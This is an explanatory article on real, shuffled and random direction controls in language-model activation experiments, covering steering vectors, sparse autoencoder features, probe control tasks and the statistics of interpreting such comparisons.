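# Real, shuffled and random plane controls in activation-space experiments

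## What are the three levels, and what is each for?

Real, shuffled and random controls are three ways of choosing directions inside a language model. Experimenters compare them to find out whether a measured property depends on what the directions mean. They choose the real directions for their meaning. They build the shuffled ones from the same data by the same procedure, but first scramble the labels or pairings that carried the meaning. They draw the random ones from a random number generator.

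Researchers use this comparison in two kinds of work. Some do steering, which means pushing a model's internal state along a direction and recording how its answers change. Others measure the geometry around a direction or a plane without trying to change any answers. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) is an example of the second kind. It tested whether holonomy, the rotation that a small frame of vectors picks up when carried around a closed loop, concentrates on meaningful planes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

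### Activations, directions and planes

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, converts each token of text (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds numbers to the list's entries. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B the list has 2,304 entries, so each activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, called that layer's activation space.

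A direction is a vector of length one in this space. Two non-parallel directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ span a plane, the set of all points $\alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$. An experimenter can shift the plane so that it passes through an activation of interest. Because a plane requires two directions, while steering requires only one, a plane can have one meaningful direction and one that is not.

Single neurons make poor candidates for meaningful directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short weighted sum:

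$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction the SAE has learned, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. The encoder, the half of the SAE that computes the coefficients, sets every negative value to zero, so a feature is either active (positive coefficient) or inactive (zero). The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the directions, so $\mathbf{d}_i$ is called a decoder direction. An inactive feature still has a decoder direction, but it contributes nothing to that activation. The SAE in Richards's experiment has roughly 16,000 features, and about 82 of them are active at a typical point.

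Some features are easy to name. Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated its Gemma Scope 2 tools with a feature for online scams, which is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". Other features are not so easy to name. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, cautions that the early hope of one concept per direction has not held up in general. "Real" therefore describes how somebody chose the direction, and does not establish that the direction has the meaning given by its label.

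### Reading a direction and pushing along it

An experimenter can use a direction to read an activation, by measuring how far the activation extends along it, or to intervene, by changing the activation along that direction and letting the model continue. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes an example of each. In the reading example, ranking features by strength on a piece of text revealed a highly active Chinese-language feature. In the intervention example, switching on a classical-Chinese feature while the model continued a modern Chinese passage moved the output towards a classical literary style.

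The usual tool for intervention is a steering vector. In the version that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested, called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the experimenter takes many prompts and gives each of them two opposed answers, one that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and one that does not. The vector is the average difference between the two activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+} - \mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\tilde{\mathbf{v}}$$

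The second formula describes the intervention. The experimenter rescales $\mathbf{v}$ to a standard length, giving $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}$, and adds $\alpha\tilde{\mathbf{v}}$ to the residual stream. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the sign and strength of the intervention.

A direction can be good for reading activations but useless for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored SAE features on how well they capture patterns in the input and how intelligibly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Removing those with low output scores made steering work two to three times better. So an experimenter who picks "real" directions by what activates them, and then measures their effect on the output, may get a weak result for reasons unrelated to any control.

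Holonomy is closer to reading. Richards sends altered activations into the next layer, but only to work out the local geometry there, and does not measure the model's behaviour.

### One factor, three levels

In experimental design, a treatment factor is a variable that the experimenter sets, and its levels are the values it takes. The preregistration template *Study Information* gives the example of sugar by mass, a factor with four levels. In these experiments, the factor is the rule for choosing directions. The model, layer, texts, strength of any push and scoring should stay the same while the rule changes.

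Raj's recent experiment uses all three levels. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, with 109 distinct steering settings, each a particular combination of vector, layer and coefficient. For each setting, Raj drew 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one and built 20 shuffled vectors by reversing each example pair with probability one half. The real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. The random and shuffled vectors both had average effects close to zero, as did a third control that used random directions matched on how much they disrupt unrelated text.

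The random level is needed because pushing a model in any direction tends to have some effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas inside a chat model, 72%, 60% and 40% of random directions at three layers passed the test for a visible effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random direction lowered one of its outcome measures by 6.58 percentage points relative to no steering. A researcher who compares a real direction only with the unsteered model will therefore attribute to the direction's meaning any effect that an arbitrary push would also have had. Sometimes this could explain the whole effect. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), all the steering vectors chosen for one chest X-ray model had effects within or near the range produced by 20 random ones.

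### Why one control is not enough

A real direction differs from a random one in several ways at once, so even if it beats the random ones, the effect may not be semantic.

Real and random directions differ most obviously in their source. A real direction comes from the model's own activations, or from an SAE fitted to them, and a random one does not. Activations are also spread unevenly through their space. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) identifies this as a problem for earlier studies that used an isotropic baseline, meaning one equally likely to point any way, because the uneven spread alone may explain some of the extra sensitivity along real directions. Typical size differs too. In the Gemma experiment, the activations' projections onto random planes were much smaller than those onto planes built from SAE features. A push along an arbitrary direction may also move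 the activation somewhere that ordinary text never takes it, which could itself make the model's response unusual. In *SteerCheck*, an audit of steering controls on the model Qwen3-14B, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) write that the isotropic control "preserves nothing but scale".

The shuffled level is meant to hold these things constant. Luo and colleagues say their version keeps the same example pairs, averaging procedure, activation geometry and scale. It is meant to remove only the consistent association between the label and the activations. If the real direction beats the shuffled ones, its advantage should not come from the source, the size or the general shape of the data.

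Neuroscientists use the same method when they decode language from brain recordings. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) feeds its decoder Gaussian noise as a first control. But noise also lacks the spatial and temporal structure of a real recording, so beating it proves little. The second control assigns the real predicted representations to the wrong words, which preserves all of that structure and removes only the match between brain signal and word.

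An experimenter needs the random level as well as the shuffled one to interpret a result where real and shuffled directions score the same. Either the method of construction produces a large effect whatever the labels, or there is no effect anywhere and all the scores are at the floor.

### Splitting the difference in two

Write $R$, $S$ and $N$ for the average measurement at the real, shuffled and random levels ($N$ for noise, since people often call the random level the noise floor). Then

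$$R - N = (R - S) + (S - N)$$

This equation holds for any three numbers. The first term on the right is meant to isolate the effect of meaning, assuming the shuffle removes meaning and nothing else. The second is meant to isolate the effect of everything that real and shuffled directions share but random ones lack, such as their origin in the model's own activations.

Suppose steering along a real direction raises the rate of some behaviour by 20 percentage points, along shuffled directions by 8, and along random directions by 3. The 17-point gap between real and random consists of 12 points between real and shuffled and 5 between shuffled and random. A researcher with only a random control would have reported all 17 points as "concept-specific", although 5 of them don't require correct labels. If the shuffled directions instead raised the rate by 18 points, the gap between real and random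 would still be 17, but 15 of those points would come with any direction built this way, whether or not its labels were correct. A random control alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In Raj's data, shuffled and random both average near zero, so nearly all of the 0.124 comes from the difference between real and shuffled.

How the total divides depends heavily on what the middle level preserves. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, although their experiment swaps features where others shuffle labels. They moved an activation in the small model GPT-2 step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the final layer's output changed most sharply. An earlier step means the output is more sensitive to that direction. The change came at step 41.11 on average when the target was another activation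 the model had produced, and at step 52.49 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Between those two they placed targets that they had made by replacing each active SAE feature with a different one. If the replacement merely matched the original in how often it is active, the average was 49.61. If the replacements also kept the angles between the strongest feature and the others, it was 43.48. The total gap of 11.38 steps therefore splits in two ways:

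| What the middle level preserves | Real against middle | Middle against random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often features are active | 8.50 steps | 2.88 steps |
| That, and angles to the strongest feature | 2.37 steps | 9.01 steps |

With the looser control, three quarters of the gap looks as if it depends on having the right features. With the stricter one it is about a fifth. Nothing about the model or the real activations changed between the rows. (Some of the difference between the two controls is mere distance, since the looser targets lay further from the starting point, and it shrinks when the step size is scaled to the distance.)

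### The assumption underneath

The split can be read as "meaning plus the rest" only if the shuffled level differs from the real level in meaning alone. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter built the directions, and the scores cannot confirm it. The shuffled directions might keep some of the meaning, or they might differ from the real ones in other ways too.

A shuffle may remove too little of the real direction. Luo and colleagues found that many of their shuffled directions still pointed largely the same way as the real one. When this happens, $R - S$ partly compares the real direction with itself.

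The real direction may also carry more than its intended meaning, so that a shuffle removes too much. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a Llama model that answered "entailment" every time and so never recognised contradictions. They built a steering vector by subtracting the model's failures from its successes. The vector appeared to repair the fault completely when they applied it only to problems the model had been getting wrong. When they applied it to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector was pushing the model to answer "contradiction". The output label had separated successes from failures almost perfectly, and the vector had picked up that label. A shuffle that mixed successes with failures would have mixed the labels too, so the real vector would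 very likely have beaten it by a wide margin without this being evidence of better reasoning.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a related problem with random controls. Measured against random vectors of equal length, its steering effect averaged 4.94 standardised units with the original coding of the answers and about zero with the coding reversed. An effect on the meaning of the answers should have remained when the coding was reversed. So in the first term of the split, "meaning" is shorthand for whatever the shuffle destroyed.

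### The names vary

Few papers call the three levels real, shuffled and random, so a reader has to check how each plane was constructed to tell which level it is.

| Experiment | Real level | Middle level | Random level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raj | CAA | label-shuffled | norm-matched |
| Luo and colleagues | CAA | sign-randomized | isotropic |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | model-generated | synthetic-baseline, synthetic-structured | random |
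| Richards | active-feature | mixed-feature | random |

Despite its name, the "random-matching control" in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) is a shuffled control. It pairs each sentence with the wrong partner but leaves the sentences unchanged. The similarity the study found between true partners drops to about zero when the pairs are shuffled.

In the Gemma experiment, Richards calls the active-feature plane the signal, the mixed-feature plane the near comparison and the random plane the far comparison. The mixed-feature plane serves as a shuffled level, since it comes from the same SAE and the same activation as the active-feature plane. But Richards makes it by pairing one active feature with a randomly drawn inactive one, not by permuting labels, and describes the result as "partly engaged, not meaningless". Comparing it with the active-feature plane therefore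 shows the difference between having one active direction and having two.

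## What does a random plane rule out?

Random directions are the easiest of the three levels to produce, because they need no data or labels. Their behaviour depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions, so an experimenter can predict much of how a random control will behave before running it.

### Drawing a direction at random

Luo and colleagues write out the usual recipe for an isotropic direction. Take $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and divide the resulting vector by its length:

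$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{z}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|}, \qquad \mathbf{z} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Drawing the entries from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, because the joint density of the $d$ draws is proportional to $e^{-\|\mathbf{z}\|^2/2}$, which depends on the length of $\mathbf{z}$ but not its direction. Entries drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would favour directions towards the corners of a cube. For a random plane, the experimenter draws two such vectors.

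Now compare $\mathbf{v}$ with some fixed unit vector $\mathbf{u}$, such as a steering vector. Their cosine is the dot product $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. Since $\mathbf{v}$ favours no direction, we can rotate the coordinates until $\mathbf{u}$ is the first axis, and the cosine is then just $v_1$, the first entry of $\mathbf{v}$. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to one, and each has the same average, so

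$$\mathbb{E}[v_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(\cos) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, $d = 2304 = 48^2$, so the cosine's standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021. The distribution is very close to normal in this many dimensions, so about 95% of random directions have a cosine within 0.042 of zero, and fewer than two in a million have one further than 0.1 from zero. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0141 across 320 isotropic directions in Qwen3-14B, close to the 0.0140 that the formula predicts for its 5,120 dimensions.

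Some researchers use this formula as a baseline without drawing any random vectors. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering vectors built from text with vectors built from images, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, which is between 0.028 and 0.036 for its three models. This threshold is easy to exceed, because vectors taken from one model's activations often point in similar directions whatever their labels are. Giglemiani and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.42 between two GPT-2 activations, measured from the SAE's constant offset. In *GEMS*, a method for injecting several steering vectors at once, Deng (2026) found cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism. A cosine of 0.1 between two steering vectors would therefore be weak evidence of shared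 meaning, even though random directions would almost never produce it.

### How much of an activation a random plane catches

Take an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and a random plane. Choose two perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{q}_1$ and $\mathbf{q}_2$ that span the plane. (Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and straightening them leaves the plane unchanged.) The projection $P\mathbf{h}$ is the shadow of the activation on the plane, and by Pythagoras

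$$\|P\mathbf{h}\|^2 = (\mathbf{q}_1\cdot\mathbf{h})^2 + (\mathbf{q}_2\cdot\mathbf{h})^2$$

Each of $\mathbf{q}_1$ and $\mathbf{q}_2$ is itself a uniformly random direction, so by the result above each term averages $\|\mathbf{h}\|^2/d$. Adding them and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square length of the shadow:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|P\mathbf{h}\|^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}\;\|\mathbf{h}\|$$

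With $d = 2304$, this is 2.9% of the activation's length. The chance that a random plane captures at least 10% of the length is $(1 - 0.01)^{1151}$, or about one in 100,000.

A plane built from active SAE features captures far more of an activation, because the experimenter picks features that are strong in that activation. This is the basic reason the random planes in the Gemma experiment had such small projections. The 3% figure does not apply exactly there, because Richards measures length by the effect on the next layer.

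The small projection of activations onto a random plane can distort a comparison. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. As a check, it replaced one or both of the plane's directions with random ones in six models. With one random direction, steering got noticeably worse in most models but stayed robust in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With two, steering had little or no effect in five of the six.

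The random planes may have failed partly because they moved the activation much less than the real plane did. A rotation within a plane changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. In a space the size of Gemma's, even a half-turn in a random plane would typically shift the activation by about 6% of its length. The plane may well have to be meaningful, but this kind of control needs to be matched for strength before the result is strong evidence for that.

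### Three families of random direction

Isotropic sampling does not account for activations varying more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes, the principal components, and orders them by the variance of the activations along each, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. The families of random control differ in how they distribute a direction's squared length over these components.

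| Family | How the experimenter draws it | Average share on component $i$ | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | normalised Gaussian vector | $1/d$ everywhere | length only |
| Leading components | Gaussian weights on the top $k$ components | $1/k$ on the top $k$, zero elsewhere | the subspace where activations vary most |
| Covariance-matched | Gaussian with the covariance of real activations | roughly $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ | the variance along every component |

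No random plane keeps the labels or the example pairs. Even the covariance-matched version loses some of the data's shape, because real activations probably form clusters and a Gaussian does not.

Luo and colleagues built their PCA control directions from the top eight components. The cosines between these directions and the real steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.3376, about 24 times the figure for isotropic directions. As derived earlier, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s/k}$ when a share $s$ of the real vector's squared length lies inside the $k$-dimensional subspace. Setting $k = 8$ gives $s \approx 0.91$. An isotropic direction would have an average share of only 0.16%, since the subspace covers eight of 5,120 dimensions.

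This makes the PCA control harder to beat. It is also less clean, because many of its draws contain a fair amount of the real direction or its opposite.

The covariance-matched family has already changed one conclusion. Earlier researchers found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and they described the SAE's errors as pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions. At layer 6, over about two million tokens, moving activations in these directions changed the next-token probabilities more than isotropic moves of equal length. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors mostly no longer looked unusual, although the match varied by layer.

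The same experiments revealed a flaw in an older control, which pushed each activation towards a randomly generated point. The direction of that push, $\mathbf{x}^{\text{target}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$, subtracts the original activation, so the push partly erases it. When the experimenters instead used the difference between two unrelated points, the effects shrank, and real and covariance-matched directions became almost indistinguishable. Giglemiani and colleagues also pushed activations towards targets, so some of the gap they found between real and random targets may come from this subtraction. However, they worked at layer 1 rather than layer 6, so the numbers may not transfer.

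### What beating the random level excludes

If a real direction has a clearly larger effect than many isotropic random directions at equal strength, the size of the perturbation alone is very unlikely to explain the result.

For geometric measurements, comparison with random planes also shows how much of the score comes from the measurement method itself. Richards's main measure is the absolute value of a rotation divided by an area. Because it cannot be negative, it will not average out to zero on meaningless planes, and numerical error alone would give a positive score. Without random planes, there is no way to tell whether a given amount of holonomy is large.

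A random plane control doesn't rule out several non-semantic explanations. One is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Nine tenths of Luo and colleagues' steering vector appears to lie in the directions where activations vary most, and an isotropic control almost never samples those directions.

Beating a random plane also doesn't rule out that the effect comes from the dictionary the direction was taken from, rather than from the particular feature chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* tested SAE features that were not active in the passage and found that pushes along them still changed the output more than isotropic pushes did. A researcher who had chosen features for their relevance to the text, and compared them only with isotropic directions, could easily have attributed the larger effect to that relevance. The features had no consistent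 advantage over covariance-matched directions. Some had larger effects and some smaller, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it typically activates.

The extraction procedure could also explain the effect. A steering vector can pick up a tendency to give a particular answer, as Yuan and Vlachos's did. A random vector has no such tendency built in, so using one as a control cannot reveal the problem. This happened in the chest X-ray experiment.

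### Chest X-rays: passing and failing the control

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* steered three models that answer questions about chest radiographs. The test set had 624 images, 390 of them labelled pneumonia. For each model, the experimenters built three vectors: one from statements about pneumonia, one from pneumonia and normal images, and one, unrelated to disease, that contrasted affirmative with negative answers. They tried each vector at five layers and nine strengths, and kept the combination with the best F1 on 100 development images. F1 combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its positive calls that are right. They then ran 20 random unit vectors at the same layer and strength.

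CheXOne-3B is the model whose chosen vectors did not stand out from the random ones, even though the comparison favoured them. Each chosen vector used the best of 45 settings, while the random vectors used a setting picked for something else.

In MedGemma-4B-IT, the pneumonia-text vector did exceed the range of the random controls. It raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868 when the threshold for calling pneumonia was fixed at a score of 0.5, but the yes/no vector raised it to 0.873. When each condition had its own threshold, chosen on separate images, the unsteered model reached 0.891 and the steered one 0.885. The vector had moved scores past an arbitrary cut-off without making the model any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A random control could rule out a generic disturbance, but it could not show that the effect had anything to do with pneumonia.

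The published random range covers only the fixed threshold. The third model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, improved from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia-text vector even after calibration, but there is no random baseline for that gain.

### Why one draw can mislead

A particular random direction usually isn't neutral, though random directions may be neutral on average. Deng ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three steering vectors active together and tested whether words associated with each vector became more likely. The prompts were 50 variants of a trolley problem and 50 of a public-relations crisis. With the real vectors, the associated words became more likely on 58% to 88% of prompts, depending on the vector, with a mean of about 77%.

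Deng then repeated the procedure with random vectors from three seeds, giving 18 combinations of seed, scenario and word cluster. The mean was 48%, about what coin flips would give, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%. For the cluster of utilitarian words, the three seeds gave 35, 38 and 5 prompts out of 50. An experimenter who used only the second seed (76%) would have seen a modest advantage for the real vector's 88%, while one who used only the third (10%) would have seen a much larger one.

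The 18 counts have a standard deviation of 8.8 prompts, much more than the 3.5 expected from 50 independent coin flips. Deng describes only four of the 18 as significant, but an exact binomial test on the published counts finds six significant at the 5% level, where chance would give about one. A likely reason is that the 50 prompts are variants of one scenario, so a vector that happens to make certain words more likely on one prompt tends to do the same on the others. Fixing that would require more random vectors rather than more prompts of the same kind.

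In two of the six clusters, empathy and minimalism, at least one of the three random draws scored higher than the real vector. Deng concludes that the shift in probabilities comes from the vectors' semantic structure. The real vectors do score higher on average, but a random control alone cannot establish that conclusion.

A single random draw can also distort the size of an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used only one random direction as its control, and that direction lowered the outcome by 6.58 points. Relative to this control, steering one way raised the outcome by 23.70 points and steering the other way lowered it by 17.78. Relative to no steering, the changes are +17.12 and −24.36, so the choice of baseline reverses which effect looks stronger. Both effects are large enough that the conclusion stands, and the paper calls its control limited.

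The number of draws needed depends on the claim. If none of $B$ random directions matches the real one, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, the smallest an experimenter can report. Twenty draws, as in the X-ray study, give a minimum of 0.048. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws in each of three control families, then realised that correcting for three comparisons raised their minimum to 3/101, or 0.030, above their threshold of 0.01. They increased the number to 320 per family, which lowers the minimum to 0.0093.

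### When a random subspace keeps the signal

We have assumed so far that a random direction misses whatever the real one contains. This is usually close enough to true for steering, but it can be badly wrong for reading information out of activations, especially if the experimenter fits a model on top of the random directions.

Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, used the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to predict brain activity, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG), in 30 people reading sentences. They reduced each 3,584-dimensional activation to its 50 leading principal components and fitted a regression for each person, plus one for everyone's pooled data. For high-frequency EEG power, the personal regressions reached an average correlation of 0.183 with the true values and the pooled one 0.020, a gap of 0.163. When they replaced the principal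 components with 50 random perpendicular directions, the correlations were 0.179 and 0.014, a gap of 0.165. The random directions did as well as the principal components, but their slightly larger gap means nothing because this was a single run.

The personal signal could sit in a handful of leading components and the result would look much the same. Subramanian and colleagues take the result as a sign that the signal is spread broadly across activation space, but this explanation is simpler. At the layer they used, the 50 leading components hold over 99% of the variance, so 50 numbers nearly determine each activation. Each random direction gives a different weighted mixture of those numbers, and 50 mixtures are generally enough for a regression to recover all 50 numbers as part of the fit. A random 50-dimensional subspace catches only about 12% of an arbitrary vector's length (root-mean-square,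 $\sqrt{50/3584}$), but the regression can scale that back up.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steer successfully at a fixed strength, but can do so when the strength depends on the context. The varying strength presumably supplies information that the direction lacks. Random directions could also detect some concepts at certain layers, though less reliably than directions chosen for the purpose.

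So the random projection is not a floor in the EEG experiment. Subramanian and colleagues got much closer to one when they replaced each word's activation with a fixed random vector, which cut the personal correlation to 0.010. When they kept the real activations but scrambled which EEG reading belonged to which word, the correlation fell to 0.001.

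## What does a shuffled control rule out?

Subramanian and colleagues made one kind of shuffled control by scrambling which EEG recording belonged to which word. The explanations a shuffled control can rule out depend on which pairing the experimenter breaks, and researchers use "shuffled" and similar names for at least five operations.

### Five operations

| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys | Rival explanation it tests |
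| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace one feature of a pair | the SAE, the activation, the other feature | the joint activity of the two features | any plane with one active feature would score as high |
| Permute which feature receives which coefficient | the number and values of the coefficients | the match between a coefficient and its decoder direction | any equally sparse code would do |
| Permute the labels from which a direction is learned | the activations, the set of labels, the fitting method | the match between activation and label | fitting any labels to these activations would give such a direction |
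| Flip signs within contrast pairs | the pairs and the size of each difference | the consistent order of the two members | any average of these differences would have the effect |
| Permute the vectors assigned to words | the vectors, the word lists and their overlaps | the match between a word and its vector | the word lists alone produce the geometry |

Replacing one feature is how Richards makes the mixed-feature plane. Sign flipping is the method that Raj and Luo and colleagues use for steering vectors:

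$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+} - \mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right), \qquad s_i = \pm 1 \text{ at random}$$

What the differences share mostly cancels, so the flipped vector is usually shorter than the real one and the experimenter has to rescale it. The cancellation is rarely complete, so some of the real direction remains in the control.

The experimenter also has to decide how widely to shuffle the vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes small trees of related concepts and compares the similarities among their word vectors with those a theory predicts. Its global shuffle lets any concept receive any concept's vector, so a tree of animals may end up with vectors for furniture and weather. Its within-tree shuffle only rearranges the vectors already in the tree, which keeps every pairwise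 similarity among them and changes only which position each vector is assigned to. The real vectors could fit the theory better than globally shuffled ones simply because related words have similar vectors, but to beat the within-tree shuffle they must also be in the right positions.

Shuffling the input words is a different kind of experiment because the model then computes new activations. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffles the tokens of 1,024-token prompts and measures the geometry again at each layer, averaging over 20 permutations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a milder version. It gives a model ten English words with their Spanish translations, then reassigns the translations so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The words,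 the query and the position of the answer stay the same, but the examples no longer demonstrate translation. After an input shuffle, any difference in geometry may come from the model processing strange text. The five operations in the table avoid this problem because they leave the original activations or word vectors unchanged.

### Control tasks for probes

The idea of training on deliberately meaningless labels has a history in work on probes, small classifiers that predict some property of a word from a model's activations. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs accurately may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may have learned the tags for itself during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much a probe can learn for itself. They gave each distinct word a random tag out of 45 and kept that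 tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tags word by word. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second was much better at memorising random ones. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

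A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. It omits that each word keeps the same random tag every time it occurs. If every occurrence received a fresh random tag, memorising the tags would not help on new text, so every probe would score near chance and the control would be very easy to beat.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether control accuracy reflects only the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. The study's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper explains that control tasks assume the activations contain no information about the random labels, but activations do encode the word's identity, which the random label depends on.

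### Exchangeability

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now often adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut a probe might take. The statistical reason is exchangeability. Labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are exchangeable if, when the null hypothesis is true, permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Given the activations $X$, this means that for every permutation $\pi$

$$(y_1, \dots, y_n) \mid X \;\overset{d}{=}\; (y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(n)}) \mid X$$

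where the symbol in the middle means "has the same distribution as". If this holds, the real labelling is only one of many equally likely labellings, and its score should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of shuffled scores. If it fails, the real labels can beat the shuffled ones for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

A shuffled control often fails because of position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict, from a hidden state in a model's written-out reasoning, whether patching that state into another run will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often than states from late ones. Suppose the success rates are 80% and 20%, with equal numbers of early and late states. A probe that uses only position will then rank a random success above a random failure 80% of the time (counting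 ties as half). If the labels are shuffled without regard to position, it will do so only 50% of the time. The 30-point gap comes entirely from position, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the probe detects something specific to each state.

The study shuffles success labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that relies only on position would gain nothing over its control. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A second control gives all states at a given position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words.

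Labels that depend on one another cause a similar problem. In a string of brackets, for example, the nesting depth changes by exactly one at each step, so permuting single depth labels can produce impossible sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026), whose tasks include bracket strings and parity (whether a running count is odd or even), instead moves whole sequences of labels between inputs. Control probes trained on the moved labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy on parity, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

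For sign flips, exchangeability requires that each difference $\mathbf{h}^{+} - \mathbf{h}^{-}$ would be equally likely to point either way if the model did not represent the behaviour. This condition fails if the answer that shows the behaviour is always the longer one. The real vector will then contain a consistent component for length, which will mostly cancel out in the flipped vectors, so the real vector may outperform them even if the model does not represent the behaviour.

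### Giving coefficients to the wrong features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, asked whether an SAE preserves enough of an activation for the model to go on predicting text as before. They replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the model's loss changed. The loss $\ell$ is the average number of bits of surprise at each correct next token. For a text $z$, a model $M$ and the same model with the SAE inserted, $S \circ M$, the reconstruction-loss gap is

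$$\Delta(z) = \left|\,\ell(M; z) - \ell(S \circ M; z)\,\right|$$

In Llama-3-8B the average gap was 10.42 bits with the SAE at layer 4 and 0.92 bits at layer 30, so how well the reconstruction works depends heavily on the layer.

For the shuffled control, they drew one random permutation $\pi$ of the feature numbers and used it throughout. Where the SAE would have multiplied coefficient $c_j$ by decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, the shuffled version multiplies it by $\mathbf{d}_{\pi(j)}$:

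$$ \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\pi} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j c_j\,\mathbf{d}_{\pi(j)}$$

Every input keeps the same number of active features and the same coefficients. Because the permutation is fixed, it also preserves patterns across inputs. If two features are often active together, the two that replace them are too.

The gap grew substantially in all three models tested (GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B). Sparsity and coefficient values alone therefore can't explain why the SAE's reconstructions work. The reconstructions also depend on which direction each coefficient multiplies.

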